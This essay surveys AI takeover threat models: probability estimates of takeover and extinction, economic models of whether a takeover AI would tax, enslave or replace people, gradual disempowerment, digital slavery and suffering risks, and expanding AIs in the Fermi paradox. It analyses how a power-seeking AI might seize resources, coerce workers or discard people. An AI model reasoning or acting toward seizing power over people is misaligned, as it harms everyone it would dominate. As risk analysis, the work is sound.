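The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader of the notes put that chance no higher than 10 to 15 percent, attributing only about 1 percent to concern the AI picked up in training and most of the rest to the hope of trading with aliens. If 12.5 percent replaces 85 and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning stays the same, the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people rises from 25 to about 80 percent. Greenblatt and the reader disagree about the same question that divides Christiano and Soares, and the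 precision of the later steps cannot settle it.

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Neither regards survival as a good outcome, since people would still have lost control of their future. Greenblatt doubts that raising the estimated chance of extinction after a takeover from 10 to 90 percent should change what anyone does about AI now.

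### How likely is a takeover?

Estimates of the danger before any takeover come from different people, who answered different questions. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* points out that extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, because it excludes permanent disempowerment, while takeover is broader, so nobody should expect the three to be equally likely.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made one of the most detailed estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he drafted in 2021. He asked how likely it was that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He broke the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

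- It becomes possible to build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world (65 percent).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40 percent).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent).
- This grows until they have disempowered roughly all of humanity (40 percent).
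- The result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His definition of catastrophe does not require anyone to die, so neither figure is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean about 16 percent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The higher answer shows how much the wording affects the estimates, and that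 a difference of five percentage points means little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 40 percent of researchers in the same survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover, because a system can seek power and fail to get it.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median estimate was 3 percent among experts on AI risk and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median estimates that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were higher, at 12 percent and about 2 percent.

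The participants debated for months and hardly moved towards each other. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, suggest where such gaps come from. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides mostly agreed on current facts and on what would be bad, but differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. More evidence could in principle narrow such a disagreement. All the estimates above date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents had broken into real companies during tests.

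### Two kinds of probability

Greenblatt's 25 percent and the surveys' 5 percent do not conflict, because his figure starts from a takeover and theirs does not. To get the chance that a takeover leads to extinction, one has to multiply:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction if there is a takeover)

| Chance of a takeover | Chance of extinction from it, at Greenblatt's 25% | Chance of extinction from it, at 90% |
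|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 22% | 5.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 13% | 45% |
| 90% | 23% | 81% |

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11 percent. This matches his estimate of a 50 percent chance that most people would die if a takeover happened. Someone can think that few people will probably die overall and still expect a takeover to kill most of them. One person who replied to Greenblatt gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, but expects about 89 percent of people to die if there is a takeover.

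Multiplying the two figures can also mislead when they come from different people. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Greenblatt's has no date for the takeover. The AI Impacts question already combines extinction with disempowerment, so its 5 percent is closer to a chance of takeover than a chance of extinction. If every such outcome came from a takeover, multiplying that 5 percent by Greenblatt's figure would give a chance of extinction of a little over 1 percent. Multiplying also makes sense only if the kind of takeover people consider likely is the kind Greenblatt had in mind. An early takeover by fairly weak AIs that had to fight for control would probably kill more people than a late one by a system that people couldn't threaten.

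## Would an AI enslave people instead of killing them?

An AI that puts no value on people's lives might still keep them alive for their work. That would depend on how much they produce, the resources needed to keep them alive, and what could replace them. Thompson has given the most detailed argument that a purely selfish AI would refrain from destroying people, and he extends it to slavery. His model leaves out the possibility that the AI replaces people with machines, and adding it changes the result.

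### Four deals over zinc

Thompson builds on his example of an AI that wants people's zinc. In the June 2026 version of his paper, he puts people in four situations, each worse than the one before.

In the mildest case, people can still punish an AI for theft, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or computing power, or making it post a bond that it loses if it steals. The AI can still get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing.

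Suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territory. People can then move part of their zinc production to an AI that takes less. An AI that takes everything this year will have less to take next year, so it may do better to take a moderate share. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can leave and the AIs don't collude, and it protects those with portable skills better than those who own a mine.

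Thompson argues that even if there were only one AI and people had nowhere else to go, it would leave them something, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much afterwards. He takes this idea from an economic theory of why secure dictators tend to tax their subjects instead of taking everything they have.

His bleakest case is an AI with a single opportunity to take what people have and no interest in what they produce later. If people pile up zinc, the AI will take it all, so they produce only enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, but it can pay in advance for zinc that people promise to make. Let E be what the AI gains from such a trade, I what it gains by ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and β how much it values a gain that arrives after a delay, compared with the same gain now. It pays in advance if

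β ≥ I/E

If the trade is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 4, β must be at least 0.8. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take the little they have.

This last case is the least convincing. An AI strong enough to take all the zinc could also seize the mine or threaten the miners into digging. In the model it does neither, and people still choose how much to produce, a freedom that slavery would remove.

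### When taxing beats seizing

For the single ruler, Thompson derives an exact condition. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later period, when people produce little. If it takes only a share each time, as a tax, it gets T in every period. S is greater than T, and T is greater than s. The AI's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures its patience: a gain in the next period is worth δ times as much to it as the same gain now. Over an unlimited future, the two policies are worth

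taxing = T / (1 − δ)
seizing = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the future output the AI would lose by seizing everything, discounted for the delay. The right side is what it gives up now by taking only a share.

Suppose S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. The condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so δ must be at least 2/3. If δ is exactly 2/3, taxing and seizing are both worth 12. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizing is worth 19.

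Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software with backup copies has no natural lifespan. He warns that a proposal to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the near future could backfire. Such systems might have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but one that gained power anyway would take everything at once.

But a long-lived AI isn't necessarily patient. An AI that sees a one-in-three chance of losing power in each period has a δ of at most 2/3, however much it cares about the distant future. δ also falls as periods get longer. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it drops below 2/3 once a period lasts a little over four years. An AI with that discount rate might tax a mine that produces zinc every month but strip a forest that takes decades to grow back.

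To apply the model to slavery, Thompson treats the AI as an owner instead of a tax collector. The calculation is the same, except that T is now what the AI gets from workers it doesn't pay, minus the cost of keeping them. He concludes that the owner's self-interest gives people a "shield against gratuitous cruelty".

But a self-interested owner would avoid only cruelty that lowers output. Cotton planters in the American South had a long-term interest in enslaved people's output, and they whipped enslaved people to make them pick faster. An owner who cared only about output would also have no reason to feed people too old or ill to work, unless abandoning them made the others work less.

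### What if machines could use the same land?

Thompson's AI can trade with people, tax them or rob them, but it can't replace them. The following extension is not in his paper. Suppose the AI can seize everything and then put machines on the same land, where they yield R in every later period after upkeep. This is worth

S + δR / (1 − δ)

so taxing people is at least as good only when

T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δR

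The right side is a weighted average of S and R. Since S is greater than T, the average is greater than T whenever R is. If machines yield more than the tax does, taxing therefore never wins, however patient the AI is. With S at 10 and T at 4, as before, the patience that protects people rises quickly as machines improve:

| What machines yield per period (R) | Lowest δ at which the AI prefers to tax people |
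|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | None |

Patience can even work against people, although Thompson expected the most patient AI to treat them best. Suppose the machines yield 5 per period but cost 20 to build. An AI with a δ below 2/3 seizes everything at once and lives off whatever people produce afterwards. With a δ between 2/3 and 14/15, it taxes them. Above 14/15, it gets rid of people and uses the machines instead, because it is willing to wait for the machines to repay their cost.

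The energy needed to feed a person gives a rough threshold for how efficient a robot would have to be to replace one. At 1 percent efficiency, crops need about 10,000 watts of sunlight to feed one person. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the same light into electricity would supply 2,000 watts. A robot that could do one person's work on less than 2,000 watts would need less land than the person, leaving aside the energy needed to build it. It could also work at night.

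The AI might replace people without killing them, but their usefulness would no longer protect them.

This extension assumes that land is scarce. If the AI had plenty of land but too few machines, it could put the machines on empty land and keep taxing the people who live on the rest. Economists' usual argument that people will stay useful assumes such a shortage of machines.

### Why comparative advantage didn't save the horse

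Thompson thinks an AI would leave zinc mining to people even if it were better at it, because its computing power might be worth far more if used to design spacecraft. People would have a comparative advantage in mining, meaning they would give up less than the AI by spending time on it, since they have nothing as valuable to do instead.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an AI that can use a certain amount of computing power to produce either $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is less than $1,200, because any other work the human could do is worth less than $200. The human therefore keeps the job despite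 being only a fifth as good at it. Smith argues that making AI more abundant wouldn't change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable things for AI to do.

Smith's argument works only if AI is limited by something that people don't need, such as chips. People and machines both need energy and land. If an AI can turn farmland and electricity into more chips, it has to consider whether those resources would produce more with a person or without one, rather than which job suits the person best. Smith accepts this and expects governments to stop AI from taking what people need to live.

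Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a more basic objection. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but it doesn't show that a worker gains enough to eat. The argument uses a standard model in which total output is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A stands for technology, K for capital such as factories, and W for land. L is labour, including any AIs that can do the same work as people, and a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c).

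If c is 0.1, a millionfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages to about a quarter of their former level, and technology four times as productive would make up for the loss. Wages would therefore fall slowly, and technological progress could offset the fall for a long time. Epoch AI answers that progress must eventually end. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

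In the past, wages couldn't stay below the cost of food, because starving workers died and labour became scarcer. AIs don't eat, so they can keep working at wages too low to feed a person. Epoch AI guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These guesses allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer to hire people, neither of which would help much after a takeover.

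Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. But if a horse does $1 worth of hauling a day and its feed, stable and care cost $1.50, the owner saves money by getting rid of it, even though hauling is what the horse does best.

Smith thinks the scarce resources were city land for stables and the time people spent caring for horses, since feed was getting cheaper. On farms, land for feed mattered too, because around 1915 horses and mules ate the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested land. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment. But they keep far fewer than before the car.

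Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, own property and vote. But a takeover would remove the protection of property and votes, and learning a new job helps little if machines do that job better too. Enslaved workers would also be more vulnerable than badly paid free workers, who can live on savings or get help from others when their wages no longer buy enough food. An enslaved worker has only what the owner provides, and the owner has no reason to keep providing it once the work is worth less than the food.

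If it was in no hurry, an AI that owned people could reduce their numbers by limiting births instead of killing anyone. The number of horses in America fell by about 5 percent a year, slowly enough that owners could have managed much of the decline by breeding fewer foals.

### The years when people would still be needed

Human labour would matter most to an AI that had taken control but whose robots couldn't yet maintain its supply chain. The philosopher Adam Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of this kind in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. A weaker AI couldn't overpower people, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them.

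Bales accepts that the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower people might also be able to do without them. But an AI could be strong in some ways and weak in others, as current technology suggests. AI agents have already broken into real companies' computers, while the best robots are still learning to fold laundry. An AI that took over mainly through its skill with software would still need people to do most physical work, and others to feed and transport those workers.

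The period in which an AI would need human workers could be short. Suppose it needs 100 million workers to keep its supply chain going, and starts with one million robots that can each do one person's work. Both figures are guesses. The number of robots would have to double about 6.6 times to replace all the human workers. That would take about seven years at one doubling a year, or 40 years if each doubling took six years, as the latest real-world doubling did.

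Thompson's result assumes that the AI and its subjects will deal with each other indefinitely, so an end date weakens it. In the last period before the robots are ready, the AI loses nothing by taking everything. People who expect this have less reason to build anything up, which gives the AI a reason to seize everything one period earlier, and so on back towards the start. The AI would also have little reason to raise children as future workers, because a child born today won't do an adult's work for about 18 years, and robots might be doing that work by then.

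Even within the zone, the AI might do better to pay people than to force them. Bales compares this to how countries often trade for what they want because war is costly and uncertain. While an AI still depends on people, they can retaliate, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Skilled workers can also do a lot of damage that is hard to trace, such as ruining a batch of chips and making it look like carelessness. An AI that controlled the supply of money or food could hire them instead.

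An AI would therefore enslave people only if it needed human work, had the strength to compel it, and gained more by compelling it than by paying for it. These conditions could hold for a few years, particularly in simple jobs such as mining, where a guard can easily see who is working. Permanent slavery across a galaxy is much harder to imagine.

### Losing control without forced labour

People could lose control of their future without being forced to work. Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower them. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people, and he concentrates on cases where they use it. In incapacitation, people can no longer build a decent life, for example because they can't get food or shelter or form relationships. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation goes. These can occur separately, as a rough classification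 of some possible outcomes shows.

| Outcome | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | Yes | In most cases | Yes |
| A guarded reserve | Yes | Depends on how strict the guard is | Yes |
| Paid work for an AI that owns nearly everything | Disputed | Only if the pay is too low | Yes |
| People keep the Earth and AI takes the rest of the galaxy | Not necessarily | No | Mostly |

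Paid work is a disputed case because people might benefit from the AI's power over them even though the AI doesn't use that power for their sake. Bales would still call that domination.

The AI's goals would determine how strict a reserve would be. The AI might only have to keep a few dangerous technologies from people to remove them as a threat, much as governments already do. People could then live much as they do now. An AI with an open-ended goal might consider even slight interference a loss worth preventing, and watch or confine people far more closely.

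People might keep the Earth because the AI cared about them slightly. Bales suggests they might also keep it because they had weapons destructive enough to make an attack too risky, and could still fire them after being hit. This is plausible if AI systems become powerful without ever defeating humanity, since an AI that had already won would surely have dealt with the weapons.

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could replace human work and thought step by step in the economy, culture and government. People would lose the influence they have through votes and purchases, along with the less visible protection of being needed by institutions. A government has to keep people reasonably content while it depends on them for taxes and soldiers, but it would no longer have to if its revenue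 came from automated companies and its security from drones.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still live well and even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need, a position Kulveit and colleagues compare to that of cattle on an industrial farm. Like the cattle, people would understand and control little of what happened to them. But farmers feed cattle because they want the beef and milk, and institutions that no longer needed people would have no such reason to look after them.

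Thompson and Kulveit et al. rely on much the same mechanism, in which a ruler treats people well if its income depends on them. They reach different conclusions because Thompson assumes that human output remains valuable to the ruler, so the AI protects people as its tax base. Kulveit et al. expect the tax base to move to machines.

In the book extract published by Live Science, Gregory Stock argues that an AI wouldn't need force. It could let people believe that it served them while they built power stations, made chips, mined rare earths and put its monitors everywhere. Stock says people already do all this, often at the expense of their families and friends. His list is accurate, but people do this work for wages and profits, in companies that other people own, and they can still decide to stop. Their work would become service to an AI only if AI systems started to decide what to build.

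Stock also undermines his claim that our usefulness would protect us. To show how easily an AI could get rid of people, he imagines it waiting a hundred years while they help it mass-produce robots that can do everything people do, then switching itself off without warning and leaving a world that depends on it in the dark. Long before the shutdown, the robots would have replaced humans as the best servants available.

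### Digital workers and suffering

If an AI wanted workers with human abilities, it could run uploaded human minds instead of keeping human bodies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes how anyone with enough hardware could copy an upload, run it faster than a biological brain, and reset it to a rested state whenever it was exhausted. In its example, a hundred copies of the best AI researchers do years of work in weeks or days.

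An owner without scruples would find emulations more practical than human slaves, because an emulation doesn't eat, can't run away, and doesn't take 18 years to grow up. Resetting it also erases any plan to resist that it has formed since the last reset.

Expansion into space matters little to whether people on Earth become slaves, but it greatly increases the number of digital slaves there could be. If each emulated person used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, today's power supply could run 200 billion of them and a complete Dyson swarm could run about 4 × 10²⁴. Early emulations would probably need far more power, but even at a million times as much, the swarm could run 4 × 10¹⁸, or hundreds of millions for every person alive today.

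Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discuss such futures in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They define a suffering risk as the risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far, and argue that such risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability.

An AI could also cause such suffering without emulations or slavery in the usual sense. It might run vast numbers of simpler programs, some of which might feel something like pain when they failed at a task. It might simulate people in detail to predict what they would do. If several AIs were in conflict, one might threaten to torture minds that another cared about. An AI that cared only about paperclips would not want to cause suffering, but it would have no reason to avoid it if suffering minds made more paperclips.

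An AI with a distorted concern for people could be worse than an indifferent one, because it would have a reason to create many human-like minds and keep them alive, perhaps in conditions they hated. Some people who study suffering risks therefore worry about AI systems that are almost aligned. Sotala and Gloor also think that a superintelligence with good values could prevent others from creating such suffering, and that some work on AI safety would reduce the risks of both extinction and suffering.

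The case that enslaved programs could suffer severely is strong, given how many minds a star could power. The probability is much harder to judge, because nobody knows which programs, if any, can suffer. An emulation of a human brain is the clearest candidate, since it would work as the brain does and would presumably complain of pain in the same words as a person. But a program designed for one job would probably do it better than an emulation and use less power. A superintelligence would then have the same reason to stop using emulations that farmers had to stop using horses. The workers it kept would probably be much less like people, so it would be harder to tell whether they felt anything.

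## What would happen to life on other worlds, and is the silent sky evidence?

An AI that spread from star to star could reach planets with life, and an AI from another civilisation could reach ours. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) cites a simulation in which 0.3 percent of the Milky Way's stars have a habitable planet that does not keep one side permanently facing its star. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 300 million planets, though nobody knows whether any of them has life.

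An AI could leave each of these planets as much light as Earth gets from the Sun and lose only about one part in 740 billion of the galaxy's starlight. If it stayed out of their systems altogether, it would lose 0.3 percent of the stars. A very slight concern for alien life might justify the smaller loss but not the larger one.

An AI from Earth would probably care less about alien life than about people. Christiano hopes that an AI would be slightly kind to us, partly because it would have learned from humans. Alien microbes would have had no part in its training. Even an AI that served people faithfully could destroy alien life. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) imagines people sending out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and terraform them to suit humans. Terraforming could wipe out any life already there.

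### Deadly probes and indifferent ones

In 1983 the astrophysicist and science-fiction writer David Brin discussed the possibility of "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that seek out young civilisations, for instance by their radio signals, and destroy them. If even one civilisation had ever built such probes, that would explain why we hear no one, since any civilisation that transmitted would soon be destroyed.

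People have been sending out strong radio signals for about 90 years. A probe 30 light years away would have detected them after 30 years and, travelling at half the speed of light, could have reached us 60 years later. Our survival therefore rules out only fast probes that are nearby and attack at once. But probes that kept the whole galaxy quiet would have to be near almost every star, including ours, so this explanation for the silence has become somewhat less likely with each decade that nothing has attacked.

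Probes that destroy all life, not just civilisations, are harder to reconcile with the survival of life on Earth. Earth's air has contained oxygen, a sign of life that distant telescopes could detect, for more than two billion years, long enough for machines to have crossed the galaxy many times.

An AI that feared rivals would have a reason to act like Brin's probes. It could ignore microbes for a very long time, since life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a species that builds computers. It would have to watch any planet with intelligent life much more closely.

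De Visscher expects a milder outcome. He thinks an AI would consider an unrelated biological species neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore it or study it. His AI would first spread in long, fast jumps, so that no single disaster could destroy it, and then settle the space in between. But it would also collect raw materials in the regions it settled, and those could include metal from a planet where such a species lives.

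He also suggests that an AI might deliberately leave us alone for now because we might build another AI with unfamiliar algorithms that it would like to absorb. If so, we would lose this protection once we had built that AI.

De Visscher's paper simulates how often the galaxy would contain civilisations we could detect. It uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of such civilisations by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the fractions that lead to planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. De Visscher drew values for these factors at random 100,000 times. In his main case, the galaxy contained a detectable AI 48 percent of the time, biological civilisations but no AI 16 percent of the time, and neither 36 percent of the time. When he made life much less likely to begin, the chance of neither rose to about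 95 percent. The simulation does not test how an AI would behave. To explain why we have not noticed any AIs, De Visscher adds the assumption that they would ignore us.

### Where is everybody?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the many places where technological life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" in a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950, but David Viewing was probably the first to spell out the paradox, in 1975.

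*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) lists signs that a civilisation spanning the galaxy might leave, including radio beacons, waste heat from structures around stars (Dyson swarms), and objects in our own solar system. Waste heat is the most relevant to an expanding AI. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would look unusually dim in visible light and bright in infrared. The Ĝ survey searched infrared data from the WISE space telescope for such galaxies and found no obvious case, as Ivliev reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026).

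This is fairly good evidence that machines have not covered most of the stars in nearby galaxies, but much weaker evidence against a few swarms in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

### If AI kills its makers, where is the AI?

A popular answer to the paradox is that civilisations build AI and the AI destroys them. The astronomer Michael Garrett defends a version of this idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), where he argues that AI could be a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations from lasting and spreading.

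In his account, AI advances much faster than space travel because software can improve without the physical obstacles that slow rockets and settlements. Every civilisation therefore develops its most dangerous technology while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups may use AI as a weapon and start a nuclear war that neither they nor their machines survive. If they avoid war, a superintelligence may kill its makers as a nuisance, for example with an engineered virus.

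Garrett estimates that a civilisation remains detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He takes 0.1 a year for the astronomical part of the Drake equation and an optimistic 0.1 for the combined chances of life, intelligence and technology. With L as the lifetime in years, the number of civilisations transmitting in the galaxy at any one time is

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

which is only one or two. Radio telescopes that look at small patches of sky could easily miss them.

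This could explain why we detect no radio signals from biological civilisations, but not why we see no sign of their machines. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilisation appears in our galaxy every hundred years, which makes 50 million in the past five billion years. If one of them had left behind an AI that filled the galaxy, we would probably live among its works or not exist. The silence can therefore be explained only if fewer than about one civilisation in 50 million produced such an AI.

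Garrett notes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space, and he takes the lack of visible ones as further evidence of a filter. But this filter would have to stop the AIs as well as their makers. A nuclear war could do that if it came before the machines could maintain themselves, but a superintelligence that deliberately killed its makers would be more likely to survive. By contrast, Olson (2017) argues in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if most aliens live like monks, badly designed AIs are "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe".

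Garrett recommends settling other planets so that some people would survive a disaster on one of them. This would help against a war on Earth, but much less against an AI that could follow people to Mars.

### Expanding bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled what the universe would look like if some civilisations expanded between galaxies as fast as they could. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), he compares the process to bubbles in boiling water, which form at random places and grow until they meet. He names an AI accident as one possible cause of such expansion.

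The main inputs are how often expanders appear, how fast their probes travel, and how long they take to change a region visibly after the first probes pass through. In Olson's standard example, probes travel at half the speed of light and visible changes follow 100 million years later. One expander appears every billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light years on a side, which contains something like 200 million galaxies. Even at that rate, expanders would by now have filled about 88 percent of the universe, and their work would already have been visible from 99.9 percent of all locations more than a billion years ago.

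Olson chose these values because they give convenient timescales, not because he thought them likely. If expansion is that fast and visible, our empty surroundings suggest that expanders are even rarer than his values assume.

Faster expansion makes us less likely to see expanders before they arrive. In another of Olson's examples, the probes travel at 94 percent of the speed of light, visible changes take 800 million years, and expanders appear half as often. In that case, expanders have filled 98.8 percent of the universe, but only 2.5 percent of the places still empty can see any sign of them. The probes follow so closely behind their own light that most places have almost no warning.

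A simple calculation shows the same effect. Light could have reached us by now from a certain volume of space and time. An expander travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light could already have reached us from v³ of that volume, and we could see it coming only if it started in the rest. This calculation allows for the expansion of space but assumes that visible changes begin at once.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Share of starting points from which it would be here already | Share from which we would see it coming |
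|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 98% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% |

If expanders prevent new civilisations from arising, observers like us can appear only in places that no expander has reached. They would find their own surroundings empty even if expanders filled most of the universe. Because of this selection effect, a sky without visible expanders is only weak evidence against very fast ones, though it is still good evidence against slow ones.

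The warning could still be long in human terms. Suppose astronomers saw an expander starting out 3 billion light years away and travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light. Its probes would already have covered nine tenths of the distance but would need roughly another 340 million years to arrive.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use this selection effect to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so one might expect most intelligent life to appear in the distant future.

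The puzzle is greater if intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance (2⁶). Long-lived planets should therefore produce nearly all intelligent life, far in the future.

Hanson and colleagues suggest that new civilisations can arise only until "grabby" ones fill space. Grabby civilisations expand, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others from arising there. Any civilisation that finds itself in an empty region must therefore have arisen early.

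Their model has three parameters. The first is how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time. They estimate from the history of life on Earth that it rises as time to a power between 3 and 12, with 6 as a cautious middle value. The second is how often such civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating our own date as typical of when grabby civilisations start. The third is how fast these civilisations expand, which they infer is more than half the speed of light because we see no large alien regions in the sky.

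On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If a grabby civilisation starts from Earth, it will meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If nothing leaves Earth, others will take at least twice as long to arrive. Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years anyway, so an alien AI is a far less urgent danger than one built here.

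The model draws a lot from very little evidence: one date, one planet's history and an empty sky. It also depends on humans having appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are almost never suitable for life, perhaps because of flares or lost atmospheres, we are not so early and don't need a deadline to explain when we appeared. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody has yet found life around a small star.

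A more robust result links quiet civilisations to expanding ones. Suppose one civilisation in R becomes grabby. With the middle estimate of the power, R must be more than 10,000 before we should expect our galaxy to have ever had even one other civilisation. If AI usually takes over and expands visibly, R is small and we are probably the only civilisation our galaxy has ever had. For the galaxy to have had many civilisations, hardly any of them can have led to this kind of expansion, whether by AI or by anyone else.

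### Could the machines be quiet?

Ivliev argues that AI-run expansion would be hard to see. He thinks a civilisation whose industry in space can maintain and extend itself will want backups in other star systems in case of disaster at home. It could send 10 kg probes at 1 percent of the speed of light. Each would need about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth receives in nine hours. At one launch a year, the civilisation could send a probe to each of the 10,000 or so nearest star systems in 10,000 years. If each probe made two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

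These outposts would use little power, lie dormant for long periods and leave living planets alone. Ivliev also expects strict limits on copying. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that uncontrolled probes could infect the galaxy, and that wise civilisations would not build them. Olson answers that their warning applies only to probes with very crude instructions.

The goal of having backups can be satisfied, because after enough of them another adds almost no safety. Ivliev's argument is therefore plausible for a cautious civilisation, or for an AI that wants mainly to survive. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to leave most of each star's light unused. Quiet expansion would therefore explain why we see no waste heat only if AIs with open-ended goals almost never escape control.

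Ivliev accepts that the silence is still evidence against old civilisations nearby, since even quiet ones should have left something in our solar system. But astronomers have barely looked for such objects. They could easily have missed a dormant 10 kg probe on an asteroid, so the lack of finds mostly reflects limited searching.

Vallstrom expects advanced AIs to hold back for a different reason. He argues that evolution favours cooperation, among machines as well as animals, and that extra resources eventually bring very little benefit. Human well-being, for example, tends to rise with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. An AI with similar preferences might see no point in filling a galaxy. Part of his evidence that old AIs behave well is that nobody has turned the solar system into paperclips.

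The paperclip observation supports Vallstrom's view only if old AIs exist, which is part of what he needs to show. His evidence for diminishing returns comes mostly from people and other animals, while an AI's goal could value every extra unit of matter equally. The kind of cooperation he describes would also do little to protect weaker species. In his example, hunter-gatherers share food because they may need each other's help later, but an advanced AI would not expect to need help from us.

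Evolution could even work against restraint. If nine AIs in ten stayed at home and the tenth kept expanding, the tenth would soon control nearly everything. Restraint can therefore explain the silent sky only if almost every AI that has ever existed within reach of us showed it.

### How much does the silence tell us?

The silence puts an upper limit on the number of civilisations that have arisen near us multiplied by the share that led to visible expansion. Either figure could be large if the other is small enough.

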